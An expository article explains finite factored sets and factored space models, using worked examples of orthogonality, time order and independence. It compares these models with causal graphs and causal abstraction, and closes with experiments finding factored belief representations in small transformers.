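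Shah admitted that he could follow each step of the proof but had no good intuition for the whole. The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues is perhaps easier to picture. Take two product distributions *P* and *Q* that differ only in the probabilities for one factor. If events *A* and *B* are independent given *C* under *P*, under *Q* and under their average, then a few lines of algebra give

(*P*(*A* | *C*) − *Q*(*A* | *C*)) × (*P*(*B* | *C*) − *Q*(*B* | *C*)) = 0.

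So changing one factor's probabilities can't alter the chances of both *A* and *B*. The rest of the proof shows that a factor belongs to an event's history exactly when some change to that factor's probabilities alters the event's probability.

They also strengthen the theorem by requiring independence only throughout some nonempty open set of product distributions, meaning under one distribution and all those sufficiently close to it, rather than under every product distribution. This is enough because we can start from a distribution inside the open set and move each factor's probabilities in a straight line towards those of any other product distribution. The difference between the two sides of the equation is a polynomial in the distance travelled, and since it is zero near the start, it is zero along the whole line.

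Some small change to the factors' probabilities will therefore break any independence that does not come from orthogonality. The 2024 paper illustrates this with two fair coins, and claims that the first result stops being independent of whether the two results are equal if the first coin lands on 0 with probability 51%. This is a mistake, because the polynomial above shows that only a bias in the second coin breaks the independence.

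### Models with hidden structure

The factors behind a set of worlds may not be visible in them. In Shah's example, whether it rains and whether the pavement is wet give four worlds, but the two are not independent. He uses three factors instead: whether it rains, whether the pavement gets wet if it rains, and whether it gets wet if it doesn't rain. These can be independent. They give eight states, two for each world, because on a rainy day nobody sees whether the pavement would have got wet without rain, and on a dry day nobody sees whether rain would have made it wet.

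Garrabrant therefore defines a *model* of a set of worlds as a finite factored set with a function *f* from its states to the worlds. Several states may map to the same world, and some worlds may have no state that maps to them. Every variable *X* on the worlds also gives a variable on the states, whose value at state *s* is *X*(*f*(*s*)), so *X* has a history in the model. Shah points out that in machine learning a feature vector usually leaves much of the world undetermined. In a factored set model, the factors include everything that affects the world.

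Garrabrant collects the evidence in an *orthogonality database*, which has one list of triples (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) where *X* and *Y* must be orthogonal given *Z*, and another list of triples where they must not be. He concludes that *X* is before *Y* only if *X* is strictly before *Y* in every model that agrees with both lists. This standard is demanding because a model can have any finite number of hidden factors.

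### Two bits

Suppose the worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24. We can arrange them by the first bit and by whether the bits are equal:

| | Equal | Unequal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| First bit 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Every entry is the product of its row and column totals, so the first bit is independent of whether the two bits are equal. The second bit is 0 with probability 0.62, and it is not independent of the first bit or of whether the bits are equal. For example, if the two bits were independent, both would be 0 with probability 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.434, but the actual probability is 0.56.

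Suppose we take the independence as evidence of orthogonality. Let *X* be the first bit, *Y* the second and *V* equality. In any model that agrees with the database:

1. *h*(*X*) and *h*(*V*) share no factor, because *X* and *V* are orthogonal.
2. *Y* and *V* together determine *X*, so *h*(*X*) is contained in the union of *h*(*Y*) and *h*(*V*). Since it shares nothing with *h*(*V*), it is contained in *h*(*Y*).
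3. *X* and *Y* together determine *V*, so by the same reasoning *h*(*V*) is contained in *h*(*Y*).
4. *V* is not constant, so *h*(*V*) contains at least one factor. That factor is in *h*(*Y*) but not in *h*(*X*).

The first bit and equality are therefore both strictly before the second bit in every such model. The probabilities are consistent with one person writing the first bit and another copying it correctly 80% of the time. The set of four worlds alone gives no reason to choose one pair of features over another, but these probabilities give a reason to choose the first bit and equality over the two bits.

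Pearl's methods can't determine how the two bits are causally related from those bits alone. The bits are dependent, so the first may influence the second, the second may influence the first, or a hidden variable may influence both. A causal graph with only the two bits as nodes can't use the independence that settles the question, because it has no node for whether the bits are equal.

Garrabrant also sees the result as a way to choose concepts. Imagine a symbol that is 0 or 1 and blue or green, with the number and colour chosen independently. He calls the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise, borrowing both words from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Number and colour are strictly before the bleen–grue distinction, at least with suitably uneven probabilities. Garrabrant thinks this is part of why number and colour are better concepts. People usually reject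 "grue" because it seems artificial, and the time order gives them a reason that doesn't depend on which words they already have.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already used this test, independence between functions of variables, for causal discovery in 2017, though only for two binary variables. The inference also overlaps with *additive-noise* causal discovery, which assumes that *y* equals some function of *x* plus noise that is independent of *x*. A researcher fits one curve that predicts *y* from *x* and another that predicts *x* from *y*, and checks which prediction leaves an error independent of the variable used to make it. If only the prediction of *y* from *x* does, she concludes that *x* influences *y*. With bits, we can add without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The error is then 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal, and the test is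 the one we just applied to the table.

Additive-noise methods assume that noise enters in a particular way, whereas Garrabrant allows any partition of the worlds and requires his conclusion to hold in models with any hidden factors. In the two-bit case, though, his advantage over Pearl comes mainly from asking a question that other researchers had already asked.

### Three bits

Garrabrant's other example adds a third bit, *Z*, and has eight worlds. *X*, *Y* and *V* are as before, so *V* is whether the first two bits are equal. His database has three orthogonalities:

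- *X* and *V* are orthogonal.
- *X* and *Z* are orthogonal given *Y*.
- *V* and *Z* are orthogonal given *Y*.

It also rules out that *Z* is orthogonal to *X*, that *Z* is orthogonal to *V*, and that *Y* determines *Z*. In every model consistent with this, *X* is strictly before *Y*, and *Y* is strictly before *Z*. A causal graph of the three bits alone would not determine the direction of influence, since *X* and *Z* are independent given *Y* whether the influence runs from *X* through *Y* to *Z*, from *Z* through *Y* to *X*, or from *Y* to both.

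The two-bit argument puts *X* strictly before *Y*. Since *X* and *V* together determine *Y*, the history of *Y* is the union of *h*(*X*) and *h*(*V*). Knowing *Y* links all of these factors, so a conditional history given *Y* must contain all of them or none. Given *Y*, the history of *X* contains all of them, and *Z* is orthogonal to *X*, so the history of *Z* contains none.

The factors in *h*(*Y*) can therefore affect *Z* only by changing *Y*. Because *Z* is not orthogonal to *X*, a change in *Y* changes *Z* for some setting of the remaining factors. Every factor in *h*(*Y*) can change *Y* and, with the others set suitably, *Z* as well, so every factor in *h*(*Y*) is also in *h*(*Z*). Because *Y* does not determine *Z*, *h*(*Z*) also contains a factor that is not in *h*(*Y*).

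To show that the database is consistent, Garrabrant gives a model with 12 states. Its factors are *X*, *V* and a third factor whose three values set the third bit to 0, set it to 1, or copy it from the second bit. States with different values of this factor can give the same world. For example, if the second bit is 1, setting the third bit to 1 and copying the second bit have the same result.

The database does not require the extra states. We can use the eight worlds as the states, with three factors: the first bit, whether the first two bits are equal, and whether the last two are equal. All six entries in the database hold in this model too. But the probabilities may require more states. Suppose the third bit is 1 with probability 0.9 when the second is 1, and with probability 0.3 when the second is 0. Then the last two bits are equal with probability 0.9 when the second bit is 1 and 0.7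 when it is 0. Whether they are equal therefore depends on the second bit, so it can't be a factor alongside the other two.

Garrabrant's third factor handles this with probabilities 0.3 for "make it 1", 0.6 for "copy" and 0.1 for "make it 0". If every world has a positive probability, eight states are enough only when the third bit's chance of being 1 when the second bit is 0 and its chance of being 1 when the second bit is 1 add up to 1, as they would if the third bit copied 0s and 1s equally reliably.

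### Fair coins

The method fails when the two bits are fair coins. Any two of *X*, *Y* and *V* are then independent, but no factored set can reproduce all three independences, because all three pairs would have to be orthogonal. A variable that is orthogonal to each of two others is orthogonal to the two together, so *X* would be orthogonal to *Y* and *V* combined. Since *Y* and *V* together determine *X*, *h*(*X*) would have to be empty and *X* constant, but *X* is 0 only half the time.

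This argument doesn't require *Y* and *V* to be independent, so one fair coin is enough to cause the problem. If the first coin lands on 0 with probability 0.7 and the second is fair, the first result is independent of the second result and of whether the two are equal, but no model makes it orthogonal to both. The inference therefore needs both coins to be biased. Shah notes that it needs biased coins and calls the fair case "accidental".

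Encryption is designed to produce such cases. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a message combined with a key of fair random bits, where each encrypted bit records whether the corresponding bits of the message and key differ. The encrypted text is independent of the message, but its history includes the message, so the two are not orthogonal. Someone who knows how the text was encrypted can leave this independence out of the database.

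We can't tell from the probabilities alone which independence to leave out. For each bit, the message and the key have the same joint distribution as the message and the encrypted text. Swapping the labels "key" and "encrypted text" would not change the statistics, so no method that uses only these probabilities could tell which came first. With two fair coins, any of the three variables could be the one derived from the other two. Additive-noise methods also can't identify the direction when the relationship is linear and both the input and the noise are normally distributed, because the errors are then independent in both directions.

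The gap matters for one of Garrabrant's intended uses. *Logical induction*, a method he and others published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He hoped to work out from these probabilities which statements depend on which. He expects distributions that are nearly uniform over four possibilities to be common there, but he has no reasonable way to represent them.

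### From data to a database

Even with biased coins, inferring time order requires assuming that an observed independence reflects orthogonality. The probabilities don't imply this, because a model with a single factor, "Which world is this?", fits any distribution and gives all non-constant variables the same place in the time order.

We can also model the two-bit data with the order reversed. The second bit is then a factor that is 0 with probability 0.62, and two more factors determine the first bit, one for each value of the second. If the second bit is 0, the first is 0 with probability 0.903, and if the second is 1, the first is 0 with probability 0.368. With the unrounded numbers, this model gives exactly the four probabilities in the table, but the second bit is strictly before the first.

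Garrabrant's method rejects this model because the first bit and equality are not orthogonal in it. Their independence depends on a coincidence among the three probabilities. If we change 0.903 to 0.8, the bits are equal with probability 0.78 when the first is 0 and 0.66 when it is 1. The 2024 strengthening shows that such coincidences never fill an open region of product distributions, so an exact one would be surprising in nature. Causal discovery with graphs usually relies on a similar assumption. Assuming that there are no such coincidences is reasonable for the reliability of a careless copyist, but much less so for coins, shuffled cards and encryption keys, which people design to have equal probabilities.

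Real data add sampling error. Suppose two coins each land on 0 with probability 0.51. The results are equal 51% of the time when the first is 0 and 49% when it is 1. After 1,000 pairs of tosses, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, too large to reliably detect the true difference of 2. After 10,000 pairs it is still about 1 point. With fewer pairs than that, a researcher would probably find all three pairs of variables consistent with independence. If she entered them all as orthogonal, no model would agree with her database. Failing to detect dependence is only weak evidence of orthogonality, and the theorem doesn't account for degrees of evidence.

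Counting every partition as a variable also creates many chances for error. Four worlds have 15 partitions and so 15³ = 3,375 triples. Eight worlds have 4,140 partitions and about 71 billion triples. Many of these triples are trivial or repeat one another, but testing even a small share of the rest would produce some apparent independences by chance.

Garrabrant suggests that we might be able to infer the order directly from the probabilities, without the database. If a model has *n* yes/no factors, *n* numbers determine its distribution, whereas an unrestricted distribution on *N* worlds takes *N* − 1. With three factors and eight worlds, the model has 3 numbers and an unrestricted distribution has 7, so most distributions on the worlds can't come from that model, however its states map to worlds. A distribution could therefore contain evidence about the factors even if it had no useful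 independences. Such evidence may often be needed, because a random map from many states to a few worlds is unlikely to leave any nontrivial orthogonality.

Selection is another problem because, if some outcomes never reach the observer, the rest can show dependences that the selection created. Garrabrant proposes letting the map assign no world to some states, so that a model can include the selection. More models would then agree with any database, so fewer conclusions about time would hold in all of them.

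### Searching the models

Each of the two examples needed its own proof. To automate the inference, a program would have to check a claim about infinitely many models, because the number of hidden factors is unlimited. In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether the problem was *decidable*, meaning whether any program could always answer correctly in finite time.

Whether a claim about time follows would be decidable if somebody found a limit on the number of states, such that any claim that fails in some model also fails in a model within that limit. A program could then check every model up to that size. Without a limit, the same search can show that a claim doesn't follow, by finding a model where it fails, but it can never confirm that a claim does follow. A program could look for confirmation by searching through proofs like those for two and three bits, but Garrabrant was unsure whether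 this could be made efficient.

Even with a bound, the search grows quickly. To cover models of eight worlds with 12 states, we can try just one factorisation of each shape, because the names of the states don't matter. There are four shapes: 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. But each shape allows 8¹² maps from states to worlds, or about 69 billion. A practical method would need to rule out most of these maps without checking each one.

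### Beyond finite sets

Garrabrant wants an infinite version of factored sets partly to describe continuous time. Causal graphs use arrows from each variable to the next, but continuous time has no next moment. In a factored set, "before" is defined by comparing whole histories, so it doesn't require separate steps.

If a model has finitely many factors but some of them, such as a position on a line, have infinitely many values, histories still exist. Garrabrant conjectures that the fundamental theorem also holds in this case, although his proof does not carry over directly. He expects the theorem to fail for models with infinitely many factors.

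His example uses infinite strings of bits, with each bit a factor, and two questions, "Are all the bits 0?" and "Are all the bits 1?" Both questions depend on every bit, so they should not be orthogonal. Under a product distribution, the first answer can be "yes" with positive probability only if the chance of a 1 shrinks towards zero along the string, and the second only if that chance approaches one. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one answer is "yes" with probability zero. An event with probability zero is independent of every other event, so the two questions are independent under every product distribution even though they are not orthogonal.

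It is also unclear how to define orthogonality with infinitely many factors, where some variables have no smallest generating set. Garrabrant considers three options:

- Two variables are orthogonal if they have generating sets that share no factor, even if neither has a smallest one.
- The history is whatever all the generating sets have in common, even if that doesn't generate the variable.
- We first bundle the factors into finitely many groups, and call the variables orthogonal if they are orthogonal in some such grouping.

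If a question's history is defined as the intersection of all its generating sets, the question "Are there finitely many ones?" about an infinite sequence of bits has an empty history. It is therefore orthogonal to itself, even though its answer can vary. This fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law, which implies that if the bits are independent, the answer is "yes" with probability 0 or 1 and is therefore independent of itself.

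Garrabrant favours the grouping option. He conjectures that it is the only option that keeps the basic rules of conditional orthogonality, including the conditional form of the rule that excluded a model of the fair coins.

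## Factored space models compared with causal graphs

In 2021 Garrabrant matched his definitions with Pearl's one by one. A factored set takes the place of the causal graph. "Before" corresponds to a directed path from one node to another, orthogonality to having no common ancestor, and conditional orthogonality to *d-separation*, a test on graphs. In December 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues proved how closely the two frameworks match and gave an example, involving an average, that no causal graph can represent properly.

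The new version of the theory uses statisticians' terms. A variable is now a function instead of a partition, and it can be any function on a product of finite sets, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ, which is now a *factored space*. A function's history depends only on its partition, so the earlier definitions carry over. Two variables are *structurally independent* given *Z* if, for every value of *Z*, their histories given that value share no factor.

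### Reading independences from a graph

D-separation is a rule for working out which independences a causal graph implies. Take two nodes, and let *C* be the set of nodes whose values we know. A path between the two nodes is a chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A node on the path is a *collider* if the path's arrows on both sides point into it. *C* blocks the path if:

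- the path passes through a node in *C* that is not a collider, or
- the path passes through a collider, and *C* contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants.

The two nodes are d-separated given *C* if *C* blocks every path between them. In the fire-alarm graph, arrows run from fire and from tampering to the alarm, and from the alarm to people leaving:

| Nodes | What we know | d-separated? |
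|---|---|---|
| Fire, tampering | nothing | yes |
| Fire, tampering | alarm | no |
| Fire, tampering | leaving | no |
| Fire, leaving | nothing | no |
| Fire, leaving | alarm | yes |

The alarm is a collider between fire and tampering. If it rings and there is no fire, tampering becomes more likely, so fire and tampering become dependent once we know that the alarm rang. Seeing people leave has a similar effect, because it is evidence that the alarm rang.

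A graph and a probability distribution meet the *Markov condition* if every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the distribution. They meet the *faithfulness* condition if every conditional independence in the distribution is a d-separation in the graph. A graph that meets both is a *perfect map* of the distribution. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A graph with an arrow between every pair of nodes has no d-separations, so it meets the Markov condition for any distribution. A graph with no arrows d-separates all its nodes from each other, so it is faithful to any distribution.

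### A vector and its mean

Let *X* be a list of numbers, *Y* their mean, and *Z* the mean plus some noise that is independent of *X*. For example, *X* could be the temperature in every room of a building, *Y* the average temperature, and *Z* an imprecise reading of the average. Two conditional independences hold:

- *Z* is independent of *X* given *Y*. Once we know the mean, only the noise in *Z* is left to learn, and the separate numbers carry no information about it.
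- *Z* is independent of *Y* given *X*. The numbers already fix the mean, so learning it adds nothing.

With nothing known, *Z* depends on both *X* and *Y*.

Suppose a graph with these three nodes were a perfect map. Nodes joined by an arrow are never d-separated, because no set of other nodes can block a single arrow. The independence of *Z* and *X* given *Y* therefore rules out an arrow between *Z* and *X*, and the other independence rules out an arrow between *Z* and *Y*. *Z* is then unconnected, so the graph d-separates it from the mean, even though *Z* is a reading of the mean.

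The graph *X* → *Y* → *Z* satisfies the Markov condition but does not represent the independence of *Z* and *Y* given *X*. The graph *Y* ← *X* → *Z* represents that independence but not the independence of *X* and *Z* given *Y*.

Adding hidden nodes doesn't help. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the *intersection axiom*: if *A* is independent of *B* given *C*, and of *C* given *B*, then *A* is independent of *B* and *C* together. D-separation satisfies this axiom in every graph, no matter how many other nodes the graph has. But with *Z* as *A*, *X* as *B* and *Y* as *C*, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

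The example with fair coins also violated faithfulness, but a slight bias in the coins removed the violation. Here both independences hold for every distribution of the numbers and the noise.

A factored space represents the example easily. Suppose *X* consists of two bits, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the noise *N* is 0 or 1. The factors are *X*₁, *X*₂ and *N*, and the histories are:

| Variable | Nothing known | Mean is ½ | *X* known |
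|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | *X*₁, *X*₂ | *X*₁, *X*₂ | none |
| *Y* (mean) | *X*₁, *X*₂ | none | none |
| *Z* | *X*₁, *X*₂, *N* | *N* | *N* |

If the mean is 0 or 1, we know both bits, and the history of *X* is empty. So *Z* shares no factor with *X* given *Y* and none with *Y* given *X*, but shares two factors with each of them when we condition on nothing. *X* and *Y* have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other, and both are strictly before *Z*.

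### Should a graph contain both?

Someone who works with causal graphs could reply that *X* and *Y* should never have been in the same graph, because the numbers don't cause their mean the way a fire causes an alarm. Nobody can change the mean while keeping every number fixed, so the two variables don't satisfy free combination. Leaving out either one solves the problem, since *X* → *Z* and *Y* → *Z* are both perfect maps.

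This is a good reply when we already know which variables are defined in terms of others and which level of description to use. It is less helpful with the pixels of an image, where choosing the level is part of the problem. Garrabrant told AXRP that parts of Pearl's work allow deterministic relations, but that inferring causes from data works much worse when they are present.

*D-separation*, with a capital D, extends the graph test by letting a graph mark certain nodes as functions of their parents. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it fails too. The two-bit strings show one way this can happen. Suppose the first bit is independent of whether the bits are equal, and a fourth variable is an unreliable report of their equality. The two bits determine equality, so the report is independent of equality given both bits. To capture this, the graph has to make equality a function of the two bits,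 which requires an arrow from the first bit to equality. But then the graph no longer shows that the first bit and equality are independent. If the graph instead makes the second bit a function of the first bit and equality, it shows that independence but not that the two bits determine equality.

### Which rules independence obeys

Intersection is one of several rules that we might expect any notion of independence to obey. Write *A* ⊥ *B* | *D* for "*A* is independent of *B* given *D*":

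| Axiom | From | Infer | Probability | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | *A* ⊥ *B* \| *D* | *B* ⊥ *A* \| *D* | yes | yes | yes |
| Decomposition | *A* ⊥ (*B*, *C*) \| *D* | *A* ⊥ *B* \| *D* | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak union | *A* ⊥ (*B*, *C*) \| *D* | *A* ⊥ *B* \| (*C*, *D*) | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraction | *A* ⊥ *B* \| (*C*, *D*) and *A* ⊥ *C* \| *D* | *A* ⊥ (*B*, *C*) \| *D* | yes | yes | yes |
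| Intersection | *A* ⊥ *B* \| (*C*, *D*) and *A* ⊥ *C* \| (*B*, *D*) | *A* ⊥ (*B*, *C*) \| *D* | no | yes | no |
| Composition | *A* ⊥ *B* \| *D* and *A* ⊥ *C* \| *D* | *A* ⊥ (*B*, *C*) \| *D* | no | yes | yes |

"No" means that the axiom fails in some cases. The mean is a counterexample to intersection for both probabilistic and structural independence. Two fair coins and the variable for whether they match are a counterexample to composition for probabilistic independence.

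Probabilistic independence satisfies the intersection axiom when every combination of values has positive probability. This requires the variables to combine freely. A list of numbers and its mean do not, because a list of zeros cannot have a mean of 1. Impossible combinations like this one allow the axiom to fail. D-separation always satisfies the axiom, so it suits variables that combine freely. Structural independence requires only the factors to combine freely, so the variables can constrain one another in any way.

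### Turning a graph into a factored space

Garrabrant and colleagues show that factored spaces can also be used in place of causal graphs. Their construction has one factor for each node and each setting of that node's parents. The factor's value is the value the node would take under that setting. A state determines a world by fixing the nodes' values in the order of the arrows. Nodes without parents take their values directly from their factors. For every other node, the parents' values select one of its factors, which supplies the node's value.

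Suppose *X* is whether a patient takes a drug and *Y* is whether she recovers, with an arrow from *X* to *Y*. *X* has no parents and needs one factor. *Y* needs two factors: *Y*₀, whether she recovers without the drug, and *Y*₁, whether she recovers with it. The three yes/no factors give eight states, which map onto four worlds:

| World (*X*, *Y*) | States (*X*, *Y*₀, *Y*₁) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 |
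| 0, 1 | 010, 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 110 |
| 1, 1 | 101, 111 |

Rohin Shah's example of rain and wet pavement has the same three factors under other names.

The history of *X* is {*X*}. The history of *Y* is {*X*, *Y*₀, *Y*₁}, since changing any one of the three can change whether she recovers, given suitable values of the other two. *X* is therefore strictly before *Y*. If we know that she didn't take the drug, the history of *Y* shrinks to {*Y*₀}.

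For the probabilities, give each factor the chances that the graph gives the node under that setting of its parents, and multiply:

*P*(state) = ∏ *P*(node = factor's value | that setting of the parents),

where the product runs over all the factors. Suppose a coin decides who takes the drug, and 40% of patients recover without it and 60% with it. The states 101 and 111 then have probabilities 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. Their total is 0.30, which is also the chance that a patient takes the drug and recovers.

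If every node has at least two possible values, a node's history in this construction consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. So one node is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other. The graphs *X* → *Y* and *Y* → *X* have the same d-separations (none), but *Y* → *X* gives a different factored space, in which *Y* comes first.

The construction also preserves d-separation, in that two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when they are structurally independent given it. By a classical theorem about graphs, d-separation holds exactly when the two sets are conditionally independent given the third in every distribution that fits the graph. By Garrabrant's theorem, structural independence holds exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third under every product distribution on the factors. These conditions are equivalent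 because every product distribution on the factors gives a distribution that fits the graph, and every distribution that fits the graph comes from such a product distribution.

Factored spaces are usually much larger than the graphs they come from. In the fire-alarm graph, fire and tampering need one factor each, the alarm needs four because it has two yes/no parents, and leaving needs two. These eight factors give 256 states for 16 worlds. A yes/no node with ten yes/no parents would need 1,024 factors by itself.

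In the other direction, from factored space models to graphs, *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* matches each diagram of overlapping factors with a set of Bayes nets, because matching each diagram with a single net turned out to be impossible. A Bayes net is the same kind of graph as a causal graph, but its arrows aren't read as causal.

### Responses to different causes

In this construction, *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are separate factors, so they are independent under every product distribution. Whether a patient would recover with the drug then carries no information about whether she would recover without it. This is implausible for real patients, because someone in good general health is more likely to recover either way.

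The graph doesn't require this independence. *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* translates a graph in which two variables cause a third by using just one extra factor for the third, whose value is a function of all three factors. We can do the same for the drug with a factor that has four values: the patient never recovers, recovers only with the drug, recovers only without it, or always recovers. With *X*, this again gives 2 × 4 = 8 states. They are the same eight states as before in a different factorisation, and the new one allows any probabilities for the four types:

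| Type of patient | *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ independent | Drug harms nobody | Nobody recovers both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Only with the drug | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Only without it | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always recovers | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chance that a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |

All three columns have a recovery rate of 40% without the drug and 60% with it, so even a perfect randomised trial couldn't distinguish them. They differ greatly in what would have happened to a particular patient, and the construction with three factors allows only the first column.

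This doesn't affect the theorems about d-separation, which concern only the variables in the graph. We could also treat *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ as mathematical devices that correspond to nothing in the world, but then we couldn't use the factorisation to work out how an individual patient would have responded. To answer that question, we would need other grounds for choosing between the two factorisations.

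### Setting a variable

A causal graph also lets us distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. Pearl writes *P*(*X* | do(*Y* = 1)) for the probabilities of *X* when somebody sets *Y* to 1, regardless of *Y*'s usual causes. Garrabrant and colleagues mention interventions only in passing and don't define an operation like this.

The construction of a factored space from a causal graph suggests how to define an intervention in that space. Setting a node means giving all of its own factors the chosen value and leaving the other factors unchanged. For example, setting both *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ to 1 makes the patient recover whether or not she takes the drug, and the chance that she took it stays at 50%. If we only observe that she recovered, the chance that she took it rises to 60%. Pearl's rules give the same probabilities.

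The method depends on each node having factors of its own, and in a general factored space a variable may have none. For example, the mean of two bits has no factors of its own, and we can set it to ½ by choosing either 01 or 10. The choice doesn't affect *Z*, which depends only on the mean, but it does affect anything that depends on the first bit. So "set the mean to ½" is incomplete unless we also say which to choose.

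### A separate model for each level

Causal abstraction starts from interventions and keeps the numbers and their meaning in separate models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it in *Causal Abstraction* to say when a simple algorithm correctly describes a neural network's internal computation. The network's activations and weights already explain its behaviour completely, but people can't follow an explanation at that level. They want a shorter one in concepts they understand, and a guarantee that it is accurate as well as plausible.

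A causal model in this theory has a set of variables and a *mechanism* for each, a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A *total setting* gives every variable a value, and a *solution* is a total setting that satisfies all the mechanisms. A *hard intervention* replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants. Every combination of values is by definition a total setting, so an intervention can produce a total setting that the original mechanisms would never allow. A factored space, by contrast, contains only states that the model already allows.

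In a *constructive causal abstraction*, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and a function that works out its value from theirs. One map, τ, translates low-level settings into high-level ones, and another, ω, translates interventions. The two models must agree however we intervene: for every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(solution of the low-level model after *i*) = solution of the high-level model after ω(*i*).

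As *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) puts it, the theory requires "interventional consistency" between the levels.

Take the two bits again, let the high-level model contain only their mean and *Z*, and compare two ways that *Z* could depend on the bits:

| Set *X*₁, *X*₂ to | Mean | If *Z* = mean + *N* | If *Z* = *X*₁ + *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | ½ | ½ + *N* | *N* |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ + *N* | 1 + *N* |

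Both interventions translate to "set the mean to ½". If *Z* depends on the mean, they have the same effect and the high-level model is right. But if *Z* depends on the first bit alone, their effects differ, and no high-level model can agree with both. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty for abstractions that discard information.

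Factored spaces detect the same bad summary without any intervention. If *Z* is *X*₁ + *N* and the mean is ½, the histories of *X* and *Z* both contain *X*₁, so *X* and *Z* are no longer structurally independent given the mean.

High-level concepts in neural networks often don't correspond to separate groups of neurons. Several concepts may be spread over the same neurons, so replacing those neurons' mechanisms would disturb all of them. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow more general interventions, which change a mechanism into a new one that can depend on the old. They show that suitable families of these interventions behave like hard interventions on a different set of variables, related to the original set by a lossless one-to-one translation. In factored-set terms, this translation replaces one factorisation with another.

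This approach can handle the mean example because the numbers and the mean never appear in the same graph, but somebody has to propose the high-level model and the maps. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to remove that requirement. It considers systems in which low-level variables define hidden factors, which then influence later low-level variables. A model of the factors alone is then a valid causal abstraction of the low-level model. The paper also gives assumptions under which an algorithm can recover the factors, and then the whole high-level model, up to simple changes in how we describe them.

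Abstraction can also make the causal order harder to read. Geiger and colleagues note that merging variables generally creates cycles, even if the low-level model had none. For example, the high-level model of bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, is a loop of equations that every sorted list satisfies. In a factored space, "before" compares one set of factors with another, so two variables can tie but the order cannot contain a cycle.

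The case for factored spaces is strongest when nobody yet knows the right variables. One space contains the pixels, the objects and every other function of the state, and the same definition of independence applies to all of them. So we can ask whether an object's position comes before a pixel's colour without first putting them in different models.

Causal abstraction is strongest when researchers know the low-level system completely and can experiment on it. Neural networks meet both conditions because researchers can measure and change every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. The theory also allows approximate abstractions, whereas structural independence either holds or doesn't. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because the networks they study are deterministic, but the theory doesn't require determinism, and *Distributionally Robust Causal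 Abstractions* uses causal models with random noise. Causal abstraction is much better than factored space models for predicting what a change to a known system would do, because it defines what a change is.

### Factored states in trained networks

Recent experiments have looked for factored representations in *transformers*, the type of neural network used in current language models. At each position in a text, a transformer has a long vector called the *residual stream*, which its layers read and add to. An ideal predictor of a sequence would track the probabilities of the hidden states that could have produced it. If the hidden state consists of independent factors, the network could store one joint distribution over all of them or a separate distribution for each.

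Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes. At every step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four. The transformers received each combination as a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432, with nothing to indicate that it had parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, but tracking it takes only two numbers because of a constraint like the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. A joint representation therefore varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10.

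After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. The prediction was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The joint prediction was below 242 because some dimensions vary very little. Networks with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had room for the joint representation, also learned factored representations. The factors' subspaces were nearly at right angles but overlapped slightly, since their dimensions added up to 14 but together they took up only 12.

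A factored representation loses nothing here because each token constrains each process separately, much like the mixing condition in the definition of conditional history. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. An implausible symbol for one process then makes the whole token more likely to be noise, which weakens the evidence from the other symbols. This links the beliefs about the processes, so storing them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level. At high noise levels, the representations later expanded and the networks made better predictions. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring, but networks may also learn beliefs about single processes first because they are easier to learn.

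Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extend the question to agents that take each other's outputs as inputs. They prove that an observer who sees all the outputs can still keep separate beliefs about each agent if those beliefs start out independent. In a transformer trained on two such agents, a linear function of the residual stream recovered the ideal beliefs about both almost exactly (*R*² ≥ 0.992).

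They also intervened on one agent's part of the residual stream, inserting the belief about that agent that a different sequence would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. This is better evidence than the linear fit because it shows that the network uses these parts of the stream to predict. The intervention didn't work for every process they tried.

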